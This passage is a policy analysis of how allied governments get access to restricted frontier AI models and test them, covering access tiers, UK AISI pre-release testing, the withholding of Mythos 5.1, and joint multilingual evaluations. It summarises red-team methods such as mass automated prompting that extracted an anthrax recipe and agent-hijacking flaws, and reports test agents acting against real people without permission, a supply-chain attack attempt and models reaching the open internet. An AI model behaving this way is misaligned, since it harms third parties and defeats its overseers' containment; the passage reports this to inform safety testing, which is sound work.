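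President Macron then led talks on the idea with leaders and technology executives on 17 June, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The National reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing was in the two sides' "mutual interest" because their financial systems are interconnected. Diplomats also appealed to American rivalry with China, arguing that trusted partners could exchange innovations among themselves and keep Beijing from catching up.

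In the final texts, the leaders agreed to share data, evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, and to use the G7's cyber expert group to exchange information about frontier models, according to passages quoted in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). They also asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI further, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Neither account mentions a promise to give anyone access to a model, and the question of whether access would go to countries or companies stayed open.

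Macron expected progress within weeks, and in July Bitter described an American-led "trusted partner" programme as a reported initiative. By 4 December there was still no public list of trusted countries or published standard for becoming one. France had meanwhile tried to set up a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, which would have partly overlapped with the programme. According to the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, Washington declined to join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying Politico Europe, reports that France plans to resume the talks in December.

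Some members of Congress want to go further. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called in November for priority access for Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). In practice, Anthropic has so far answered the question from Évian by approving organisations, and the American government takes part in approvals for the highest tier.

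### Whom to approve

Approving whole countries is simple and gives allied governments something definite to plan around. But it lets in careless companies in approved countries and shuts out well-run hospitals in unapproved ones. Approving individual organisations matches access to risk more closely, because a developer can check a company's registration and security. It also takes more work, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need advanced tools.

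Approving individuals limits the number of passwords a thief could steal. Suppose one user in 5,000 loses control of an account each year. If 200 organisations have 25 users each, we should expect one such loss a year. With 75 users each, we should expect three. With 100,000 organisations of 25 users each, we should expect 500 losses a year, so most organisations should probably receive only results.

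These methods work best together. An agreement between governments could make a country's organisations eligible and commit its cybersecurity agency to vouching for them. The developer could then approve each organisation, and the organisation could name its users. Nationality should matter little when organisations choose users, because a Canadian engineer who has passed a background check at a Belgian utility is no more dangerous than a Belgian colleague who has passed the same check.

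### Where the model runs and who keeps the logs

If the model runs on American servers, the developer can guard the weights, but the partner has to send its code to a foreign company. A data centre in the partner's country could keep the code there. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors wants the United States to build such infrastructure in trusted countries, and Anthropic is considering Australia for a centre to train its models.

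An American company running a model in an ally's country would still have to obey an order from Washington to cut off access. But the ally's government would have legal power over the data centre, as France had over the compressors in 1982. The developer sees that power as a danger, because a government that can keep a model running can also demand the weights. The two sides can't both have full control, so a partner that wants the model hosted locally may have to accept American guards and inspections, or settle for an older version.

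Logs raise a similar conflict. Anthropic normally keeps users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days to check for misuse, but a ministry has good reason to keep those records to itself. Anthropic is preparing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's own systems and runs automated checks on them there. This would protect the ministry better, but it would make it harder for the developer to investigate a suspicious pattern across several customers. As a reasonable compromise, the partner could keep the full record and send the developer only the requests that the checks flag.

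### Who may withdraw access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs to act fast when an account is stolen, but a trade dispute doesn't justify the same speed. An access agreement could vary how much notice a partner gets according to the reason for the change.

| Reason | Who decides | Notice |
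|---|---|---|
| An account looks stolen | Developer | None, but an explanation within a day |
| The organisation breaks the rules | Developer, with a right of appeal | Five days, or none if harm is likely |
| The model itself may be dangerous | Supplier's government | None, but the order lapses after 14 days unless renewed with reasons |
| Policy changes for other reasons | Supplier's government, after talks with the ally | 90 days |

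A government could evade the 90 days by calling a political decision a safety decision. But it would then have to give reasons every two weeks, and an ally's experts could check them, so the evasion would at least be embarrassing.

### A grid operator's access, from application to revocation

An imaginary company that runs Belgium's high-voltage electricity grid wants help sorting through reports of flaws in its software, and Defense Access is enough for that. It also wants to know whether an intruder in its office network could reach the computers that open and close circuit breakers. Testing this means attacking its own critical systems, so the company needs Specialized Access, but running a power grid doesn't automatically qualify it.

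A company's administrator sends Anthropic one application with the company's registration details and a description of its work. For Specialized Access, the company must also show it has authority to test these systems and explain what it couldn't do with Red Team Access. It must attest that it uses background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing. If it hires outside testers, the testing firm must apply separately.

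The company may have Defense Access within two days. The rest of the review has no target date and involves the American government, but Belgium's government has no formal role. A trusted-partner agreement would help most with this second part. Under it, Belgium's cybersecurity agency could vouch for the company, and the American government could promise an answer within, say, 30 days.

Once approved, the company names up to 25 users. They work on a replica of a substation, because Anthropic forbids physical damage and a wrong command on the live grid could black out a town. Suppose the model finds 12 urgent flaws, but engineers can repair only four a month because they have to wait for planned outages. For three months, anyone who steals the list of findings can do as much harm as someone who steals a password to the model. The company should guard the list as carefully as the password and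 ask Anthropic to keep no copy.

One of the flaws is in a safety device that utilities in Texas also use, and only the manufacturer can fix it. Since September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but that rule doesn't cover this flaw because nobody is exploiting it. The access agreement should therefore require the company to tell the manufacturer and both countries' cybersecurity agencies within a day. Texas would then learn of a flaw in its grid because a Belgian company had access to the model.

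Six months later, someone starts using one engineer's account to ask how to break into a Dutch operator's network. Anthropic suspends the account within minutes. Under the terms suggested above, it tells the company's security team why the same day, and the other 24 users keep working. The team finds that the engineer's password was stolen, and the engineer returns with a new login a week later.

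Then Washington suspends the model for every foreign user, including the Belgian company, which has done nothing wrong. The harm depends on how the company has used the model. If it ran a large search twice a year and kept the results, its engineers can go on making repairs, perhaps with help from a weaker downloadable model. If it relied on the model to watch its network day and night and dismissed the staff who used to do that, it is in serious trouble. Until allies have a binding promise of notice before a suspension, critical services should use restricted models only for periodic searches whose results they can keep.

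## Letting an ally test a model before release

UK AISI looks for faults in models while developers can still change them, so it needs access earlier than the banks and electricity companies that use restricted models to look for faults in their own software. It relies on developers to provide this access voluntarily. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some afterwards, according to Hansard.

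A developer can also refuse access. In May 2024, six months after the institute's launch, a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute couldn't get companies' future models, Research Professional News reported. The committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused, because refusing broke an agreement made at the Bletchley Park summit, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

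### How the testing works

Some tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four testers asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

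Other tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a simulated company network. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In April 2026 an early version of Mythos became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Testers learn more if they get versions of a model that the public doesn't. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" variants while it tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A helpful-only model answers dangerous questions because its developer hasn't trained it to refuse. By comparing it with the normal version, testers can tell whether the normal version lacks dangerous knowledge or has only been trained not to reveal it. Developers still don't tell the institute how they trained their best models.

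A developer could also submit one version and sell another, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* calls a "bait-and-switch". Testing again after release partly addresses this, because testers can compare the released model with the one they were given.

No law guarantees the testers a minimum number of days, and a short test can miss a lot. When UK AISI tested the early Mythos, it limited each attempt on its simulated networks to 100 million tokens. The model was still improving at that limit, so AISI expected that it would have done better with more tokens. A tester with a few weeks' access can run only tests that already exist, because new ones take longer than that to prepare. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK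 cybersecurity test* (2026).

The testers send their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. In 2025 British and American testers attacked successive versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed their design in response. OpenAI took one business day to fix two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web for its user. In some conditions an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of a session and impersonate the user.

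A developer may release a model whatever the testers find. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said UK AISI had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, including ways to get instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released it anyway. The minister who replied didn't say whether Anthropic had fixed those faults (Hansard).

UK AISI published its findings on the early Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute keeps much of its other work private, partly because publishing a way round a safeguard would help attackers. The government also refuses to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute has, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Hansard), so outsiders can't easily tell when a developer stops sharing models with it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that even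 his Commons committee had waited almost two months for the institute to respond to a request to meet.

### The US–UK agreement of April 2024

On 2 April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. They published two joint pre-release evaluations that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The British institute's list of posts contains no later joint report with the Americans on an unreleased model, though both institutes continued to test the same companies' safeguards in 2025.

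UK AISI and CAISI still work together publicly on other models. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. UK AISI published the result a month after the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments, so the partnership let the public see American work that might otherwise have gone unpublished.

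Kimi K3 was an easy case because no American company had to share anything. The promise to share access to models is harder to keep because it covers the models each government most wants to protect, almost all of which are American.

### How Britain lost early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers might have to allow for up to 30 days of government access, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The National Security Agency would run classified tests, and a classified threshold would determine which models the framework covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the American government would see these models before any other "trusted partner".

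The executive order expressly claimed no power to require developers to get permission before distributing a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Anthropic therefore remained free to give UK AISI early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did so. But after the export control letter of 12 June, developers had reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

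Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" had the model and that it was working with the American government to add foreign partners. That didn't explain the change, because Mythos 5 had also been restricted to American organisations when the institute was allowed to test it, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

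In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its relationships, he wrote, let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He chose his words carefully and didn't promise that the institute would see every model.

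On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

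A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The British tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits that policy only if American agencies had started earlier and finished in time. The policy fits less well with Mythos 5.1, which American organisations had been using for three weeks by then. The agencies may still have been repairing their own systems, or Anthropic may have made the decision for other reasons.

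Some in Britain took the episode as a sign that more like it would follow. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign testers with early access may look to US officials like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI.

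### The reversal, and what has happened since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech at Imperial College London the next day that his government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access". He also mentioned talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

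Narayan named only one of the models the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, so this example didn't show that the problem was solved. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Although Narayan had just won back access, he warned that it might not be permanent, and he argued in the same speech that Britain should stop depending on technologies "it cannot understand or control".

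UK AISI seems to have kept its access to OpenAI's models. On 1 December it reported on its tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with an attack, according to The Jakarta Post. Ordinary customers can't turn those safeguards off, so OpenAI was very probably still giving the institute special versions. It isn't clear whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

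There is less evidence about Anthropic. AISI's posts from October include a study of the older Mythos 5 but no assessment of Mythos 5.1. The institute may have tested the newer model privately, since the government says little about such testing. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether British testers ever had access to Mythos 5.1, the only model known to have been withheld.

### The case for an American first look

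If the American government gets a model before anyone else, it can use it to find and fix flaws in its own networks before attackers have the same tool. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes how the June executive order combined early access with work to strengthen government and critical infrastructure networks. The government is responsible for those networks, so it is reasonable for it to want a period of exclusive access.

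How much a first look achieves depends on how fast the government can fix weaknesses. Narayan said that a central British service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. At that speed, American agencies could finish most urgent fixes within a 30-day first look. If they took 50 days, many weaknesses would remain when the developer released the model to everyone, and withholding it from about a hundred British civil servants until then would have made little difference.

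Recent incidents give the Americans a better argument. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Each extra test site is another place where this can happen, and an American company may be blamed.

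However, Anthropic's own review described four cases in which its models reached the open internet during tests that the company had thought were closed. Keeping the models in the United States wouldn't have prevented these cases. A better response would be to require every test site, American or British, to meet the same security standard before it receives a model. UK AISI published an account of its security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that more work remained.

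### What a second tester adds

Suppose a new model has 100 serious faults and each institute, working alone, finds 70 of them. If their errors are independent, the British should find 21 of the 30 faults that the Americans missed, leaving 9. If both institutes miss the same faults, all 30 remain and the second test only confirms the first.

Real testers will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Then

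share missed by both = 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

At a correlation of 0.5, the two institutes together miss about 20 faults, so the second tester finds about 10 that the first didn't. A fully independent tester would find about twice as many, but those 10 are still a third of the faults that would otherwise have reached the public.

The institutes can also find more faults by dividing the work than by testing independently. Two testers that each find 70 of a model's 100 faults could in principle find all 100 between them if each concentrated on what the other was likely to miss. The institutes partly did this with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with tricks for hijacking an AI agent in an attack that succeeded about half the time, while UK AISI concentrated on whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

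Government testers are also likely to find different faults than the developer's staff would. A company can't judge how close its model comes to a real weapon design if it isn't allowed to know the design. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes this argument for official testing, and it also supports testing by a second government, because British and American agencies don't hold identical secrets.

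A second institute's tests add less when both institutes use the same tools. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, and governments, companies and researchers rely on its evaluations, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Shared software makes it easier to check one institute's results against another's. But if both use the same questions and the same scoring program, an error in the program will mislead both.

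The loss is also greater if the excluded tester is the stronger one. UK AISI has roughly eight times CAISI's budget, though money doesn't translate directly into faults found. Suppose the British would find 80 of the 100 faults and the Americans 50, with independent errors. Together they would miss 10. Excluding the Americans would raise that to 20, while excluding the British would raise it to 50.

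These figures assume that the developer fixes every fault the testers find. If it fixes only half, adding a second independent tester reduces the number of faults that reach the public from 65 to about 55, rather than from 30 to 9. The American government therefore loses more by excluding the British when developers fix more of what testers find.

### Making access last

A useful test of any arrangement is whether it would have got Mythos 5.1 to the British testers in September.

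| Arrangement | Who could still block access | Would it have secured Mythos 5.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the company | The company, or Washington by putting pressure on it | No, Anthropic already had an arrangement with UK AISI |
| Memorandum between governments | Either government, at short notice | No, one already existed |
| Treaty | A government that withdraws or uses an exception | Probably, if it covered restricted models and Anthropic was willing |
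| British statute | A company that doesn't offer the model in Britain | Probably not, since only American organisations had it |
| Agreed simultaneous testing | Whoever can break the underlying agreement | Yes, if Washington kept to it |

**Company agreements** are quick to make and can give testers the unusual model versions they need. UK AISI announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. If one of its partner companies withdrew, it would still have others, but they all answer to the US government.

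A memorandum such as the 2024 agreement gives officials on both sides a reason to keep working together, and the joint work on Kimi K3 suggests that the cooperation survived a change of president. A memorandum can also set out a procedure in more detail than a treaty usually would, but a new official can ignore it without breaking any law.

**A treaty** would make it harder for Washington to refuse. The 1958 agreement on nuclear weapons shows that the two countries can make binding promises about very sensitive technology, though Congress first had to change American law. A treaty on testing could stop the American government from obstructing access, but it wouldn't by itself require a private company to grant it. Negotiators would also have to define a frontier model in a way that would still make sense several years later.

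Many people support a British AI statute. In July 2025 the government promised AI legislation when an MP asked about mandatory testing (Hansard). In September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth".

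A statute would help if a company wanted to sell a model in Britain but didn't want anyone to test it. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model there. A statute might also make developers less open. The EU's AI Office has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. A company that fears a fine may hand over only what the law requires and withhold the helpful-only version. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving a separate regulator the power to delay a release and keeping UK AISI as a testing body.

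Any of these arrangements could include **simultaneous testing**, in which both institutes receive the model on the same day and tell each other at once about flaws in software that both countries use. The American government would lose its time alone with the model, so it may prefer a short head start. This would reduce the share of faults the British find by a fairly small amount. If each institute finds a constant share of the remaining faults every day, and would find 70% in a 30-day testing period, then starting ten days late would leave the British with 20 days, in which they would find about 55%.

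| British access in a 30-day period | Share of faults both miss, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| All 30 days | 9% |
| Last 20 days | 13% |
| Last 10 days | 20% |
| None before release | 30% |

A ten-day head start would give American agencies time for their most urgent repairs and keep about four-fifths of the benefit of having British testers. The two governments could add this schedule to their 2024 agreement without waiting for a treaty. As with a suspension order, any extension could lapse after a week unless Washington renewed it and gave its reasons.

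Parliament could support the schedule with a narrow law requiring developers that sell in Britain to tell UK AISI when they are withholding a new model at another government's request. American secrecy rules might sometimes stop a company from giving the reason, but it could still say it was withholding the model. British ministers would then know from the first day that there was something to negotiate.

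## Running joint evaluations across countries

British and American testers who receive a new model on the same day still have to test it in the same way, or they can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or from the testing. In late 2024, three governments working through the International Network gave one model the same set of school maths problems, and its scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The network has since spent much of its time finding out where such differences come from.

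### The International Network

The Network's ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Each takes part through a government testing body or similar office. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain is coordinating their work in 2026.

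The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the Network has "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. Neither it nor NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says why the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The new name reduces what members have to agree on. Washington and Brussels can agree on how to count a model's wrong answers even though they may never agree on which AI risks deserve a law. The change probably also made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

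The members still want different things from the Network. NIST says CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", while the British institute writes about building trust in AI. The same test can serve both purposes, as long as nobody expects the Network to decide what should happen when a model performs poorly on it.

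### The three exercises

The first exercise was a trial run in October and November 2024, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. American, British and Singaporean testers ran Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, on three public *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. One contained school maths problems, one tested reading comprehension and one measured performance in 14 languages. The testers knew the maths and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models, but they mainly wanted to practise testing together.

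The second exercise, first published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, though some languages got only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm.

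On average, one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report doesn't identify which model got which score, so it is little help to a ministry choosing between them. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, however, English results were worse than those in other languages, about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. English tests therefore don't reliably show a model's best or worst performance.

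The testers counted refusals separately, because a model can give a harmless answer to a harmful question without refusing. When the models refused, they generally gave reasons or suggested something legal instead. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they tended to avoid a flat "no", which would be impolite. A program that detects refusals by looking for "I can't help with that" would miss many of these refusals.

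The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts of it. In Singapore's part, agents working in nine languages faced 156 tasks that could lead to fraud or a leak of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but involved, for example, a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger of the two models passed 46% of the time on average, and the smaller passed 23%.

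These low pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some cases if it couldn't work its tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A pass rate of 23% therefore doesn't mean the agent did harm the other 77% of the time.

In the other part, led by Britain, three members ran two more models on 119 hacking exercises, ten times each. To see which settings affected the results, they changed one at a time.

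### Who took part

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led, ran tests | Led, ran the main language tests | Led on fraud and leaks, ran tests |
| Britain | Co-led, ran tests | Led on hacking, ran tests | Led on hacking, ran tests |
| United States | Co-led, ran tests | Not on the published list | Not on the published list |
| Japan | Not named | Co-led, ran its own tests | Translated and graded |
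| Australia | Not named | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Not named | Supplied a hacking benchmark, graded French | Wrote tasks, ran variations |
| South Korea | Not named | Translated and graded | Ran variations |
| European Union | Not named | Joined discussions | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Not named | Translated and graded Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and graded Farsi |
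| Kenya | Not named | Graded Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, graded Kiswahili |

The report on the first exercise mentions "input from other Network Members" without naming them. The full reports on the second and third list nine members and leave out the United States. So do two pages from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

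The Americans may still have helped with the second exercise. Its first summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), credits "Members of the International Network" in general. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, record some American input on the hacking analysis but rate the evidence as weak. They found no American role in the third exercise, though a footnote in that exercise's report credits CAISI with the software for one of the hacking benchmarks. The American government changed hands between the first exercise and the second, which may explain the Americans' apparent absence, but CAISI still hosted the San Diego meeting.

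Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Kenya wrote fraud tasks based on risks it knows well, but Singapore ran them and marked the results by its own scheme. If Singapore lost interest, it isn't clear that Kenya could repeat the test. This may be an efficient division of labour, and the documents don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger part. But if a coalition wants more of its members to be able to test models, and not only translate, it has to let them run models.

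As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint testing exercise after the third, though the Network has published guidance on testing since changing its name.

### One model, three scores

The 2024 maths benchmark shows how testers can accidentally produce different results. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, but the American team recorded a score of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

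The teams exchanged code and records and read the model's answers together. They traced the problem to how much text the model could write and how each team's program picked out the final answer. If a model reaches its length limit just before it writes "42", the program marks the response wrong even if the reasoning was right. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

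Singapore at first recorded 101 mistakes per 1,000 problems and later recorded 38, so about five-eighths of the model's apparent mistakes were faults in the test. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because the British used different solved examples.

This test covered school maths, but suppose it had measured a dangerous skill and the three governments had agreed to restrict any model scoring above 95%. The Americans would have restricted this model, and the other two governments would have allowed it. The disagreement would have come from a length limit, but each government might have suspected the others of bending the rules to help or hurt a company.

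Other settings mattered more or less than the testers might have guessed.

| What the testers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Length limit and reading of answers | Singapore's maths score rose by 6.3 points |
| Instructions for the reading benchmark | Scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| *Temperature*, or how randomly a model chooses its words | One hacking agent did worse at high settings, the other barely changed |
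| Token limit for hacking, doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Removal of one of the hacking agent's tools | No significant effect |

The result for token limits may not hold for newer models. The models of 2025 stopped improving well before they reached the limit, but the early version of Mythos that UK AISI tested in 2026 was still improving at 100 million tokens. Testers need to recheck the limit for each new generation of models.

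### When people and automated graders disagree

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so testers often have another AI model grade them. In the second exercise, the AI's grades differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages.

The judge's most common mistake was accepting a response because it included a warning. In one prompt, a user who has a lock of a named man's hair asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needs its root and must be stored properly, then recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of that recommendation, but the human grader rejected it because the model had helped someone test another person's DNA.

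Agents are harder to mark, since the judge has to follow a whole series of actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judges in the third exercise disagreed with the human graders about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Part of the increase may be because the organisers, after feedback from the second exercise, kept the judges' marks off the human graders' main sheet to avoid influencing them. People probably disagree with a machine more often when they haven't just seen its answer.

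A disagreement rate doesn't tell us how far a judge distorts the final score. For that, we need to know the direction of its errors:

judge's pass rate − human pass rate = share wrongly passed − share wrongly failed

Suppose the judge and the humans disagree on 20% of answers, and we treat the humans as right. If the judge wrongly passes 15% of all answers and wrongly fails 5%, its pass rate is 10 points too high. If it wrongly passes 10% and wrongly fails 10%, the errors cancel and its pass rate is right, even though it misgrades one answer in five.

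The direction of the judges' error can also change with the language. In the third exercise, the judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. If a judge adds 10 points to the safety score in one language and takes off 5 in another, a model that is equally safe in both will look 15 points safer in the first.

Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Most languages in the second exercise had only a few graders, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

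### A procedure for a joint test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is written for independent testers, but much of it also suits governments working together. The steps below combine it with lessons from the exercises. Suppose Britain, Japan and Kenya want to know whether a new banking agent leaks customers' details.

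The three governments should first agree on who will use the evaluation's results and which results would change a decision. The French institute recommends this for testers with little money, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but it is good advice for well-funded testers too. The governments also need to settle unclear cases, such as whether an agent that tells a customer's husband her balance has leaked data. In the third exercise, graders differed over whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The partners should write down their decisions before anyone sees the model, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the result.

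All three teams need the same version of the model from the same provider, because some providers run compressed versions that perform worse. They should also use the same settings and record them, including the instructions, the temperature, the limits on length and reasoning, the agent's tools, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. Each team should then run the same 50 harmless questions. The teams should compare the answers one by one, because the total scores will be too noisy to reveal a small fault. This comparison would probably have revealed Singapore's problem.

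To find the most a model can do, each team may have to improve the instructions it gives the model during testing. The Network advises doing this on one set of tasks and reporting results from another, and suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final test. With only 156 tasks, that leaves 31 to 47, and a pass rate near 50% would be uncertain by 14 to 18 percentage points either way. Teams running a small joint test should either write more tasks or keep the instructions fixed.

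**Tasks need translating, then checking.** A correctly translated question can still fail to test what it was meant to test. The Canadian team found that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was no longer improper there. With agents, the translator also has to change the software around the task. If the customer is Wanjiku in the Kiswahili task but still Mary in the test database, the agent will fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

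Countries should run the tests in parallel, each testing the agent in its own language and on a common English set. If Kenya's English results match Britain's, a poor result in Kiswahili probably reflects the agent rather than how Kenya ran the test. Having one country run everything, as Singapore did for most of the second exercise, would be cheaper, but the others wouldn't catch its mistakes or learn to run the tests themselves.

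The partners should also repeat each test. Singapore's main results in the second and third exercises came from a single run per model and language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and two languages have to differ by roughly 11 points before we can be fairly confident that the gap is real. Using the same tasks in both languages lowers that threshold a little.

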